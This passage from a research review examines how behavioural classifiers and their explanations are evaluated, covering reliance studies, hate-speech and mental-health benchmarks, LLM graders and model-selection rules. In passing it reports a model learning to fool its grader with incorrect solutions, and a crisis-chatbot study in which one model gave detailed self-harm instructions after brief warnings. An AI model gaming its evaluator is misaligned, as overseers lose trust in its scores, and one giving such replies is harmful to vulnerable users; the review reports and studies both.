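Their data on how often radiologists followed the advice do not clearly support that conclusion. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time with the plain version. The difference was larger for correct diagnoses, which they followed 91% to 94% of the time with the reasoning and 81% to 90% without it. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept good advice.

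GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. One extra correct diagnosis in 20 could account for several of the 7.2 points. The results still favoured step-by-step reasoning after the team adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy, but the benefit was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong. Those cases tended to be easier, which left less room for improvement.

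The list of five diagnoses did worse. When its first choice was wrong, radiologists followed that choice 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything not on it. A behavioural classifier that gives several possible labels, each with a short justification, might have the same effect. For example, a moderator choosing between "harassment" and "hate speech" could overlook that a post might be a joke between friends.

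### Judging deceptive reviews and hateful posts

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, ran an experiment closer to behavioural classification than skin diagnosis is. Online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with different kinds of help from a simple word-counting classifier that was right 87% of the time. Each group had 80 workers, and each worker judged 20 reviews.

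Unaided people are usually no better than chance at this task. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the classifier, without showing its label, helped only slightly. Showing the label raised accuracy from near 50% to roughly 61%, a relative gain of about 21%. Stating the classifier's accuracy as well brought the gain to about 46%, for an accuracy of roughly 73%. Even with the most effective help, people were less accurate than the classifier alone.

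Adding highlighted words to the label had about the same effect as stating that the classifier was accurate, so the explanations may have worked largely by giving workers a reason to trust the classifier in general. Workers followed correct labels more often than wrong ones, so they could partly tell them apart. But when Lai and Tan varied the stated accuracy, workers trusted the labels more with almost any figure than with none, even when the figure suggested that the classifier was poor. A line such as "confidence: 60%" may therefore increase trust even when it is meant as a warning.

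The highlighted words were also hard to check, because a reader cannot tell from a word whether the writer ever stayed at the hotel. Some of the words may simply reflect the flaw described earlier, that the genuine and fake reviews came from different sources.

Explanations can be more useful for hate speech, because they can point out an insult that a reader has missed. A post may contain no slur and still imply that a group is lazy or dangerous. *BiasX* (2023) describes an experimental design for testing whether spelling out that implication helps. Some participants see only the post, some also see which group it targets, and others read a fuller explanation written by experts or by GPT-3.5.

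Comparing the last two groups shows whether good explanations help moderators and whether the model's explanations are good enough to do so. If only the experts' explanations helped, the platform would need a better model. If neither helped, better writing would probably not solve the problem. If moderators also see a label, the test should include enough posts that the model gets wrong, because overreliance can appear only on those posts.

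### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

People have caught a deployed model's mistakes without any explanation of its output. Staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a statistical tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on public records. It marks the highest-risk calls for mandatory investigation, which staff can skip only with a supervisor's approval.

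For a time, a technical fault made the tool misread some of the records, often as zeros, so it displayed wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

The staff used the tool but didn't follow it blindly. They investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for mandatory investigation before it was introduced, and 71% afterwards. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of reports whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. These seem to have been good decisions, because more than half of the investigated reports in this range whose scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated reports.

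They were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66% of all the reports it marked as mandatory. Overestimated scores lower on the scale had little visible effect on their decisions. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from rejecting some marked reports, and investigating a family needlessly may seem safer than leaving a child in danger.

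The tool gave only a score, with no reasons. But the staff had heard the caller's account and could open the same public records, which still held the correct information. They had also done this work before the tool arrived, so they knew how to judge a report without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably explain the result, though they could not test each one separately.

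It is unclear whether an explanation would have helped. If the tool had listed the facts behind each score, staff might have noticed "no earlier reports" for a family they knew well and discovered the fault. They might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider both possibilities, and the corrupted electricity data are a small piece of evidence for the second.

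The study is limited evidence about whether people catch mistakes. It counted a score as "wrong" if it differed from the one the tool should have displayed, but that correct score could also be wrong about the child. Most of the errors were small, and a fault in reading the records is probably easier to notice than a subtle misjudgement based on correct data. Staff who simply read the records would tend to agree with the correct score, because it was based on the same records.

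A randomised trial supports the idea that a tool and its users can make up for each other's weaknesses. In *Better Together?*, which had a sample of 4,681, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave some child-protection workers an algorithm to use when deciding which cases to investigate. Access to it reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that they paid more attention to information that complemented the algorithm as a result of having it. The trial compared workers with and without the algorithm, so it does not show how much an explanation would add.

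### What readers can check a label against

People in the laboratory and field studies had different information, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. In the experiments on income, hotel reviews and moles, most participants were not experts, and they had little or no information that the model lacked. An explanation could only give them another way to interpret the same facts. The hotline staff had separate evidence about the family, so they could notice when the score did not fit that evidence.

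Real responsibility may also have made the staff more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied too heavily on automated advice when they were under time pressure or had complex tasks, but less so when they had to answer for their decisions. They add that overreliance has appeared mostly in studies of diagnosis and monitoring, such as in aircraft cockpits. In studies of predicting behaviour, users have more often ignored good advice after seeing the model make mistakes. Assessing suicide risk involves both kinds of judgement, so an explanation that increases trust could help counsellors who trust the model too little but mislead those who already trust it too much.

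Field studies also have weaknesses. The wrong scores in Allegheny County were not randomly assigned, and none of the field studies compared a label with an explanation against the same label without one. The laboratory studies did, so they are better evidence of what an explanation adds. In most of them, explanations increased reliance on the model without clearly improving accuracy.

Explanations have helped most when readers could evaluate them. Radiologists made better use of correct advice when it came with reasoning, and physicians' confidence better matched their accuracy. Non-experts have benefited mainly when the model was usually right, or when its wording reflected how likely it was to be wrong. Asking people to decide before they see the model's answer is promising, but the evidence is weak.

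For behavioural classification, this suggests giving reviewers something to check the label against. A counsellor can ask a person directly about suicidal thoughts, which is a far better test than rereading the model's explanation. An analyst can look up whether an employee with suspicious night-time logins was on a night shift. A short explanation could still speed up the review by naming the detail to check, if the reviewer has time to check it.

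## How do existing benchmarks score labels and explanations?

Few buyers of a classifier can run experiments on their own staff, so most will start from published benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a method for scoring a model's answers. Labels are simple to score once each case has a reference label. Explanations are harder to score because two good explanations of the same label may share almost no words. Researchers have compared a model's explanation with words people highlighted in the text or with reasons an expert wrote. They have also asked experts or another language model to grade the explanation.

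### Matching the words that people highlight

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) was the first hate speech benchmark to include people's reasons for their labels. Three online workers labelled each of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab as hateful, offensive or normal. When the majority considered a post hateful or offensive, workers also highlighted the words that justified the label, on average five or six words in a post of about 23.

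Suppose a person highlights a five-word phrase and a model picks out five words, three of them from that phrase. Together they have marked seven different words and share three, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. This fails because the benchmark counts a match only when the overlap is above 0.5. Four shared words would give an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67, and pass.

Overlap measures plausibility because it compares the words the model picked out with the words people picked out. The benchmark also has two tests of faithfulness. One deletes the words the model picked out, which should lower its confidence in the label if the model relied on them. The other keeps only those words, which should leave its confidence about the same.

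The table shows three of the original models and a newer one from *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper that tests several ways of training on the same highlights. Each model's words are the ones it gave the most *attention*, a weight it assigns to each word while processing the post. Lower is better in the last column.

| Model | Accuracy | Highlights matched (F1) | Confidence lost without the words | Confidence lost with only the words |
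|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN (an older type of network), trained on highlights | 62.9% | 0.222 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT, trained on labels only | 69.0% | 0.130 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, trained on highlights | 69.8% | 0.120 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, newer training on highlights | 69.6% | 0.539 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

The most accurate of the original models matched the fewest highlights. Mathew and colleagues suggest that, for some tasks, people might prefer a slightly less accurate model with much better explanations. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, also warns that an accurate hate speech model may not reason as people do.

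The last row suggests that the original trade-off came mostly from the training method, since the newer model matches over four times as many highlights at nearly the same accuracy. Its explanations look much more like a person's, but it is unclear whether the chosen words matter more to the label. Deleting them lowers the model's confidence no more than before, although its result on the second faithfulness test did improve.

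A model could do fairly well on overlap without understanding the posts. On a looser version of the score, which counts single words, a model that marked every word of an average post would get about 0.38. The most accurate of the original models got 0.41. Marking slurs from a list would also work well, since three words that workers often highlighted appear in 30% of the hateful posts. A model can also pick the right words and still give the wrong label. In one of the paper's examples, BERT picked out several of the words that people had highlighted in a hateful post, but labelled the post offensive rather than hateful.

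People also differ in which words they highlight. Muscato and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.49 for agreement on the highlights, so they also train and test models on graded highlights, which give a word more weight if more people marked it. This keeps the disagreement in the data but requires several annotators for every post.

### Matching an expert's written reasons

Language models write sentences, so later benchmarks compare whole explanations. *MentaLLaMA* (2023) presents a family of open models for analysing mental health posts, trained on 105,000 examples that its developers built with ChatGPT's help. The models labelled posts almost as well as the best specialised classifiers and, according to the paper, wrote explanations of human quality. These results look more encouraging than the original hate speech results, but the developers scored explanations automatically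 with BART-score, which tracked human ratings only moderately. The paper acknowledges that this limits its conclusions. BART-score uses a language model to estimate how probable one text is given another, so like overlap with highlights, it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Simpler scores count shared words. ROUGE-1, for example, compares single words regardless of order. If an expert writes "high risk because the writer has a plan" and a model writes "low risk because the writer has no plan", six of the eight words in each sentence match, so the score is 0.75 even though the model reached the opposite conclusion. A model that wrote "Imminent danger: they have chosen how and when to die" would agree with the expert but score zero because the two explanations share no words.

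*Natural Language Explanations for Suicide Risk Classification Using Large Language Models* (Stern, Goh and colleagues, 2024) scored explanations with ROUGE-1 and a similar measure, BLEU. Four models built on Llama 2, an open model from 2023, rated the suicide risk in Reddit posts as none, low, medium or high and explained their ratings. Five doctoral students in psychology wrote explanations for comparison. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, had the highest ROUGE-1 score (0.495) but the lowest F1 for its labels (0.32, compared with 0.41 for the model with the highest F1).

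The ROUGE-1 figures are only a rough guide. Each model's score for the whole dataset is well above its score for any of the four risk levels, which would be impossible if the overall score were an ordinary average. The students also sometimes wrote in fragments, which lowered the scores of models that wrote full sentences.

In the most serious error that Stern and colleagues describe, a model rated a sample post low risk and cited a history of cutting. The post mentioned sadness, loneliness and some thoughts of suicide, but never cutting. Measuring word overlap would barely detect this error, because a few invented words hardly change the score of a long explanation. A psychology professor on the team also noticed that the models gave too little weight to earlier suicide attempts, one of the most important signs of risk.

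### Looking for symptoms and expert criteria

A benchmark can avoid some of these problems by checking whether an explanation makes the right points, whatever its wording. Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025), in *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, had mental health professionals mark the phrases that showed depression in 1,017 social media posts and link each post to one or more of 12 symptoms, such as hopelessness or loss of energy. They score a model's explanation with the formula

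quality = 0.3 × phrases + 0.4 × symptoms + 0.3 × (coherence / 5)

"Phrases" is the share of the experts' phrases that appear in the explanation. "Symptoms" is an F1 score for the symptoms the explanation names, which software finds by keyword search. "Coherence" is a rating from 1 to 5 by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Clinical experts helped choose the weights and gave symptoms the largest one because symptoms matter most for treatment.

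GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0.45 and 0.62 on phrases, between 0.55 and 0.63 on symptoms, and between 0.67 and 0.72 overall. Coherence has 30% of the weight, but every model scored between 4.93 and 4.99 on it, so it added about 0.3 to each overall score and changed the differences between models by at most 0.003. This made the explanations look better than they did on the clinical measures alone.

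Bolegave and Bhattacharya call the phrase score "faithfulness", but it measures only whether the model identified the same phrases as the experts, not whether those phrases led to its conclusion. It also does not penalise extra text, so a model could get full marks by quoting the entire post. For GPT-4.1 without examples in the prompt, that would add about 0.11 to an overall score of 0.70. The overall score would still rise unless the coherence rating fell by nearly two points.

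The formula does not measure false alarms. The researchers selected posts that showed distress or disclosed something personal, so a model that labelled every ordinary complaint as a symptom of depression could still score well.

*T-FIX*, the benchmark of expert alignment, uses criteria that apply to a whole task. For each task, OpenAI's o3 model searched the literature and drafted a list, and one specialist corrected it. GPT-4o then scores an explanation in three steps:

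1. It splits the explanation into separate claims, such as "the patient is 72".
2. It discards claims that the input does not support or that do not help to explain the prediction.
3. It compares each remaining claim with the criteria and gives it 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none.

The final score is the average over all claims, with discarded claims counting as zero. One criterion for sepsis is that people over 65 are at greater risk. The claim "at risk because the patient is 72" scores 1, while "at risk because the patient is 37" scores 0.5 because age is relevant but the conclusion is wrong.

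Counting discarded claims as zero penalises a model for inventing evidence, which word overlap does not do. But averaging rewards explanations that say little, since one with three textbook signs and one irrelevant detail scores 0.75, while one that names only a single textbook sign scores 1. The quality of the criteria also depends on the judgement of the one specialist who approved them, a limitation that Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge.

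### Asking specialists for a rating

Xu, Kadambi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description*, asked clinicians what they thought of a model's explanations. In a common test for dementia, people describe a drawing of a kitchen in which children are stealing cookies while a sink overflows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, read transcripts of these descriptions and rated seven aspects of each speaker's language from normal to severely impaired, supporting each rating with quotations. One aspect was whether it was clear whom "he" and "she" referred to.

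The study's two headline figures, an accuracy of 85% and an average agreement of 3.99 out of 5 with the explanations, measure different things. The 85% is the accuracy of a separate statistical classifier, which used Claude's ratings to predict who had dementia among 48 people. Its reported sensitivity was 79% and its positive predictive value 90%. If half of the 48 had dementia, as in the dataset as a whole, the classifier missed five patients and wrongly flagged two healthy people.

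The average agreement rating of 3.99 comes from eight speech-language pathologists who read Claude's output for ten transcripts. They also saw each person's diagnosis and score on a standard cognitive test, so they already knew whether to expect signs of impairment. Someone who knows that a speaker has Alzheimer's disease may readily accept that a vague "he" is a symptom. Agreement averaged about 4.3 for the four healthy people and 3.8 for the six patients. It was lowest, at 3.25, for a patient with fairly mild impairment. A screening tool would be most useful in such cases, but one patient is too few to show that agreement is generally lower for them.

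Such ratings measure how plausible an explanation is to a specialist, and partly its expert alignment. Developers could raise them by choosing easy cases, revealing the right answer first or teaching the model to sound professional. The pathologists' comments were more informative than their average rating. They noticed that Claude risked false alarms by treating casual forms such as "hafta" as signs of impairment and by marking people down for not describing the characters' thoughts, which nobody had asked them to do.

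Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some less transparent BERT-based classifiers have been more accurate on this task. They consider the readable ratings and explanations a significant practical advantage, but they did not test whether clinicians made better diagnoses with them.

### How reliable is a model as a grader?

Experts are expensive, so researchers often have a language model grade the explanations. The grader can assess coherence, plausibility or expert alignment, depending on its instructions. Like a human reader, it cannot judge faithfulness from the text alone. A model can also learn to fool the grader, as Kirchner and colleagues' large model did with its incorrect solutions.

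In the depression benchmark, GPT-4.1 graded explanations leniently. It was instructed to check, among other things, whether the explanation correctly linked phrases to symptoms, yet it gave nearly full marks to explanations whose symptom scores averaged about 0.6. It also graded its own explanations alongside those of the other models.

Havaldar and colleagues checked their grader more carefully. Human annotators judged about 92% of its matches between claims and criteria to be correct, counting borderline cases as half correct. But the annotators were doctoral students in machine learning, and they agreed with one another only moderately (kappa = 0.41). The specialists the team interviewed broadly agreed with the grader, though less so in medicine. Replacing GPT-4o with either of two other models left the ranking of the tested models much the same.

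The most detailed check of a model's grades against human grades is in *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chatbots handle mental health crises. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, graded chatbots' replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using written criteria for each type of crisis. On a sample that two people also graded, its grade was within one point of theirs 84% of the time, compared with 95% between the two people.

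That 84% is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that gave every reply a 4 would be within one point of any human grade from 3 to 5. The average error is more informative. GPT-4o mini was off by 0.65 points on average, while the two people differed by 0.46. Averaging the grades of three models did not help. GPT-4o mini was very consistent when it regraded the same reply, but it could have been repeating the same mistakes.

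### What a single score can hide

The same study scored labels and replies separately. Three models first sorted 206 messages into six types of crisis (such as self-harm or violent thoughts) or "no crisis", and the researchers compared the results with four experts' labels. Five models then replied to about 2,000 other messages.

| Model | Agreement with experts on labels (kappa) | Average grade for replies | Harmful replies |
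|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.631 | 4.94 | 0.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Not tested | 4.92 | 0.51% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Not tested | 4.75 | 2.79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.581 | 4.72 | 0.80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.645 | 4.55 | 0.47% |

GPT-4o mini agreed most closely with the experts on labels, though only slightly more than GPT-5 nano, but its replies received the lowest average grade. It often recognised a crisis but answered with a stock apology and a suggestion to see a professional. GPT-4o mini also graded the replies, so favouritism towards its own is unlikely to explain the ranking.

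The average grade is misleading too. Grok 4 Fast had a higher average than GPT-4o mini but gave harmful replies six times as often. For messages about self-harm, 17.5% of its replies were harmful, against 2.9% for GPT-4o mini. Its harmful replies often gave detailed instructions after a brief warning. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the rate of such failures is a better measure of safety than the average, which seems right for a service where one reply could contribute to a death.

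A more accurate model can also agree less with experts. Bhagat, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Accuracy is Not Agreement*, had models decide from police reports whether a car crash was related to an intersection. The reference labels came from a coded field on the crash form, and four traffic experts separately judged 50 of the reports. The most accurate model, a version of BERT, matched 83.0% of the reference labels, but its agreement with the experts had a kappa of 0.41. Claude matched 79.0% of the labels and had a kappa of 0.81 with the experts.

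One report describes a car that slowed for a turn, was struck from behind and ended up in the intersection. BERT labelled the crash as intersection-related, relying heavily on the word "intersection". All the experts disagreed, because the car was hit before it got there. If people often fill in forms by looking for the same word, a model can gain accuracy by copying their mistake.

The paper's broader claim, that more accurate models agree less with experts, has weaker support. It holds among eight of the nine models, but the ninth was right only 58% of the time and still agreed with the experts better than BERT did. Some of the figures also conflict, so the statistics are weaker evidence than the example of the car. If Claude matched the experts on 94% of the reports, as the paper states, and the reference labels on 79%, then the experts must have matched those labels on at least 73%. But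 individual experts matched only 49% to 67% of the labels, and their majority verdict matched 61%. The paper also gives two different values, 0.52 and 0.20, for the agreement among all four experts.

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) provides a clearer case, from insider-threat detection. A program simulated 51 days of activity at a company, including emails, chat messages and logins, and language models wrote the text. Because the program controlled the events, it recorded who had done what. Ten language models first flagged employees for investigation and then gave a verdict on each.

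Eight of the ten models had the same verdict score, an F1 of 0.80. Each caught both real threats in this part of the test and wrongly accused the same innocent employee. They differed in how many people they investigated. When the models examined records from a period before any wrongdoing, DeepSeek v3.2 flagged 1 of 48 innocent employees, while Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39. The verdict score does not count employees who were flagged and then cleared in the second stage, although an unjustified investigation can still harm them.

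The wrongly accused employee was the victim of a phone scam that gave the attacker access to his account. All ten models connected the phone call with the suspicious login, but only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that someone else had used the account. A benchmark that checked only whether an explanation cited the call and the login would have given all ten full marks, including the eight that drew the wrong conclusion. However, the simulation had only two real threats and one company, so a single verdict separates a score of 0.80 from a perfect 1.00, and the ranking could easily change in another simulation.

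Flynt also scores the suspicious behaviours that each model cites, but gives credit only for the exact names on a fixed list. A model that describes the right behaviour in its own words gets no credit, so this component of the score partly measures how well a model follows formatting rules.

### Which measures appear together

The benchmarks usually score the labels and compare the model's reasons with people's. Few test whether the explanations are faithful, and none of these studies measured whether explanations changed anyone's decisions.

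| Study | Labels | Stated reasons | What drove the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (Mathew and colleagues; Muscato and colleagues) | Accuracy, F1 | People's highlights | Deleting words |
| Suicide risk (Stern and colleagues) | F1 | Shared words | Not tested |
| Depression (Bolegave and Bhattacharya) | Symptoms only | Experts' phrases, model's rating | Not tested |
| Dementia (Xu and colleagues) | Accuracy, F1 | Specialists' ratings | Tested for the classifier, not for Claude's reasons |
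| Seven expert tasks (Havaldar and colleagues) | Accuracy | Experts' criteria | Not tested |
| Crashes (Bhagat and colleagues) | Accuracy, agreement with experts | Not scored | Influence of single words |
| Insider threat (Flynt) | F1, false alarms | Named behaviours | Not tested |
| Crisis messages (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues) | Agreement with experts, repeat runs | Not scored | Not tested |

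The hate speech benchmarks come closest to covering both accuracy and faithfulness, but they tested small models that explain their labels by highlighting words. Newer models write paragraphs instead, and researchers would need something like the counterfactual tests described earlier to check whether those are faithful. These tests require only edited messages and repeated runs, so expense probably doesn't explain why researchers left them out. In the crisis study, the models had to write a short explanation with every label, but the researchers scored only the labels and the replies.

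These gaps are hard to fill by combining results from separate studies, because the experiments on human decisions mostly used different models and tasks from the benchmarks. A crisis service therefore cannot look up one model and learn how often its labels are right, whether its reasons are true, and whether counsellors make better decisions when they see those reasons.

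## How should an evaluation weigh the two?

A service that has measured all of this for every model on its shortlist still needs a rule for choosing one, because different rules can lead to different choices from the same measurements. It could add up weighted scores, set a minimum for each property, or pick the most accurate model and use explanations only to break ties. It could also estimate the harm that the final decisions would cause.

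### Two models and their reviewers

In an invented example, two models screen 10,000 people, 200 of whom are at risk, and staff review every flag. Model A, from the earlier screening example, has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, but gives no reasons for its flags. Model B has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 93%, and gives a reason for each flag. Reviewers clear some of the false flags and wrongly dismiss some of the true ones. In the last column, B's reasons are so fluent that reviewers clear fewer false flags than they would with A.

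| | A, bare flags | B, helpful reasons | B, misleading reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 180 | 170 | 170 |
| False flags | 490 | 686 | 686 |
| False flags that reviewers clear | 50% | 75% | 40% |
| True flags that reviewers dismiss | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| False flags left | 245 | about 172 | about 412 |
| Cases missed in the end | 38 | 38 or 39 | 38 or 39 |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 94.9% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
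| Team accuracy | 97.2% | 97.9% | 95.5% |

*Team accuracy* is the accuracy of the final decisions that people make with the model. If B's reasons are helpful, B leads to better decisions than A despite being less accurate, with 73 fewer false flags and about as many missed cases. If B's reasons are misleading, B leaves 167 more false flags than A. B raises 686 false flags before review, and A leaves 245 after review, so the two models tie on false flags when reviewers clear about 64% of B's.

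Team accuracy has the same flaw as plain accuracy, because flagging nobody would score higher than any column in the table. An evaluation therefore needs to count missed cases and false flags separately.

### Adding up scores

Suppose an evaluator rates explanations from 0 to 1 and averages that rating with sensitivity. A model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a rating of 0.60 scores 0.75. A model with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a rating of 0.85 scores 0.775. The second model ranks higher because of its explanations, although it misses 60 of the 200 people at risk and the first misses only 20.

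The result is even worse if plain accuracy replaces sensitivity. A perfect model scores 1.00 for accuracy and a model that never flags anyone scores 0.98, so the second model would rank higher if its explanation rating were 0.03 better.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) ranks 326 image classifiers by a weighted mean of nine qualities, including accuracy, robustness and size. It measures each quality in standard deviations from the average model. With the default weights, accuracy counts for one sixth of the total.

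Hiera-B-Plus, the second-ranked model, has confidence scores that match its accuracy less closely than the third-ranked model's do (calibration errors of 0.0130 and 0.0023). It ranks higher mainly because it performs more evenly across classes of object. A user who needs trustworthy confidence scores would probably prefer the third-ranked model. Hesse and colleagues accept that different users need different weights. When they doubled the weight of one group of qualities at a time, the top five usually stayed much the same, but one family of models dominated when they emphasised evenness across classes.

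Measuring in standard deviations makes different scales comparable, but it does not make the qualities equally important. If the sensitivity of a set of crisis classifiers has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, an explanation rating one standard deviation higher makes up for missing two more people out of 200 in crisis. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the same improvement makes up for missing twenty. The number of missed people that a better explanation makes up for would then depend on how much the compared models vary.

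Hesse and colleagues left explainability out because measuring it depends on the explanation method, which may vary between models. A weighted sum may still be useful for shortlisting models before anyone knows what they will be used for, but it seems a poor way to choose a suicide-risk classifier.

### Minimum standards

A service could instead reject any model that falls below a set minimum on any property, such as 85% sensitivity or a certain score on a faithfulness test, so that good prose can't make up for missed cases. This rule suits requirements that people do not want to trade off against other qualities, including the legal duties described earlier to give reasons.

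The minimum has to apply to true cases and non-cases separately. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) demonstrates this with *conformal prediction*, a method in which a model gives a set of possible labels that is guaranteed to include the right one, say, 90% of the time. The paper tests the method on 15 datasets with a rare class, such as fraudulent card payments. The usual guarantee covers all cases together, so a model can meet it by being right about the common class. In the worst results, the set contained the right label for fewer than 1% of the rare cases. Setting a separate guarantee for each class raised the coverage of rare cases by an average of 61.7 percentage points.

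Any cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. Model B passes if the minimum sensitivity is 85% and fails if it is 86%, even though its final decisions may be better than A's. Chance also affects the measured sensitivity. If a test with 200 true cases gives a sensitivity of 85%, the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 89%. And if several models pass, the service still needs another rule to choose between them.

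### Accuracy first

The third rule is to rank models by accuracy and compare explanations only when models tie. Under this rule, Model A would rank first in the example, however much Model B's explanations helped the reviewers.

Exact ties are rare, so a service would have to treat small differences as ties, and this can make the ranking circular. Suppose three models have sensitivities of 90%, 88% and 86%, the less sensitive models give better explanations, and differences of up to 3 points count as ties. The 88% model beats the 90% model on explanations, and the 86% model beats the 88% model on explanations, but the 90% model beats the 86% model on sensitivity because they differ by 4 points. Each model loses to another, so the rule does not identify a best one.

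The rule also assumes that the most accurate model makes the best partner for a person. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argue that it may not. They consider a person who can either accept a model's answer or do the task themselves, which takes effort. A correct decision is worth 1, a mistake costs b, and doing the task costs e. If the person is right with probability a, accepting is the better choice when

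confidence ≥ a − e / (1 + b)

For a person who is always right (a = 1), with e = 0.5 and b = 1, the threshold is 0.75. When the model's confidence is below that, the person redoes the task, so the model's accuracy on those cases does not affect the outcome. A model that makes more mistakes overall can therefore produce better results when paired with a person, if its extra mistakes fall among the cases people redo and it is confidently right more often on the rest.

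Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise this team benefit instead of accuracy. On data about hospital deaths, a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 0.881 to 0.877, while its expected benefit rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But expected benefit uses the model's confidence in the right answer as the chance of a correct decision. When they scored each decision as right or wrong, the benefit fell from 0.800 to 0.765. Benefit scored this way fell on all four real datasets and rose clearly only on an artificial one they built to illustrate the idea.

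They also simulated the users, who were perfectly rational and trusted the model's confidence. The argument shows that the most accurate model need not be the best teammate, but the experiments are weak evidence that this often happens in practice. The gains also tended to shrink as the penalty for mistakes rose, because the simulated users then redid more cases themselves. On the hospital data, the gain disappeared when the penalty for a mistake was five times the reward for a correct decision.

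### Harm from the final decisions

The fourth rule compares the outcomes for people. If a wrongful flag counts as 1 unit of harm, a missed case as m units and the work of one review as r units, then

harm = m × missed cases + false flags left + r × reviews

This is also a weighted sum, but it adds up effects on people, so a good explanation lowers the total only if it improves a decision or saves work. In the example, suppose a missed case is 20 times as bad as a wrongful flag, and a staff review of one flag is r times as bad as a wrongful flag. Model A's harm is then 20 × 38 + 245 + 670r, or 1,005 + 670r. With helpful reasons, model B's harm is about 942 + 856r, where the review term is larger because B raises 186 more flags. B is better if r is less than about a third. With misleading reasons, B's harm is about 1,182 + 856r, and A is better whatever the value of r.

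The weights given to misses and false alarms matter more when the models make different kinds of mistake. Hu uses a similar formula without reviewers. Among the models tested, OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items and flagged 10% of harmless ones, while Qwen2.5-32B missed 9% and flagged 19%. If 2% of items are harmful, OLMo causes less total harm unless a miss counts more than about ten times as much as a false alarm.

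The value of m is a judgement about which errors are worse, so no experiment can determine it, and people disagreed about it in the patient surveys. An evaluator can instead report the range of values over which each model scores better. In the example, the two models miss almost the same number of people, so m hardly affects the choice, and the service can choose a model without agreeing on m.

A more serious objection is that the total leaves out some wrongs. If a platform removes a post without giving a reason, the user may have a legitimate complaint even if the removal was correct. The formula also does not account for who bears the errors, so a model that concentrates its mistakes on speakers of one language can have the lowest total. Minimum standards can deal with both problems, so the most defensible approach seems to be to reject models that fail a short list of them, then choose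 the remaining model whose final decisions cause the least harm.

### How much the reasons themselves add

Models A and B differ in both their labels and their reasons, so measuring the value of B's reasons requires comparing B with and without them. If reviewers who saw B's flags without reasons cleared 50% of the false flags and dismissed 10% of the correct ones, as they do with A's, 343 false flags would remain and 47 people would be missed. Helpful reasons reduce these numbers to about 172 false flags and 38 or 39 missed people.

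A third option is for the service to add equally helpful reasons to A's flags without changing its labels. By the same calculation, this would leave only about 122 false flags and 29 missed cases, which is better than either original model. As discussed earlier, it is uncertain whether a second model could write such reasons for A.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) develops this approach in general terms, defining the *behavioural value* of an explanation as the improvement it causes in people's decisions. It also proves that an ideal reasoner who sees the whole case and the model's label gains nothing from an explanation derived from that case and label, because it contains no new information. An explanation can help real people because they overlook things. It could also help a counsellor who sees one message when the model has read hundreds.

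It is therefore worth testing people without explanations first, to see how much they could improve. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments, explanations changed people's accuracy in judging the sentiment of product reviews by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Researchers could have predicted this from a pilot study, because the explanations contained little useful information that people's judgements did not already reflect.

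In the other experiment, Lai and Tan's test with hotel reviews, highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by 10 points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the 3-point difference could be due to chance. If a test compared reasons only with bare labels, the whole gain would seem to come from the content of the reasons. Guo and colleagues also cite a review of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions overall.

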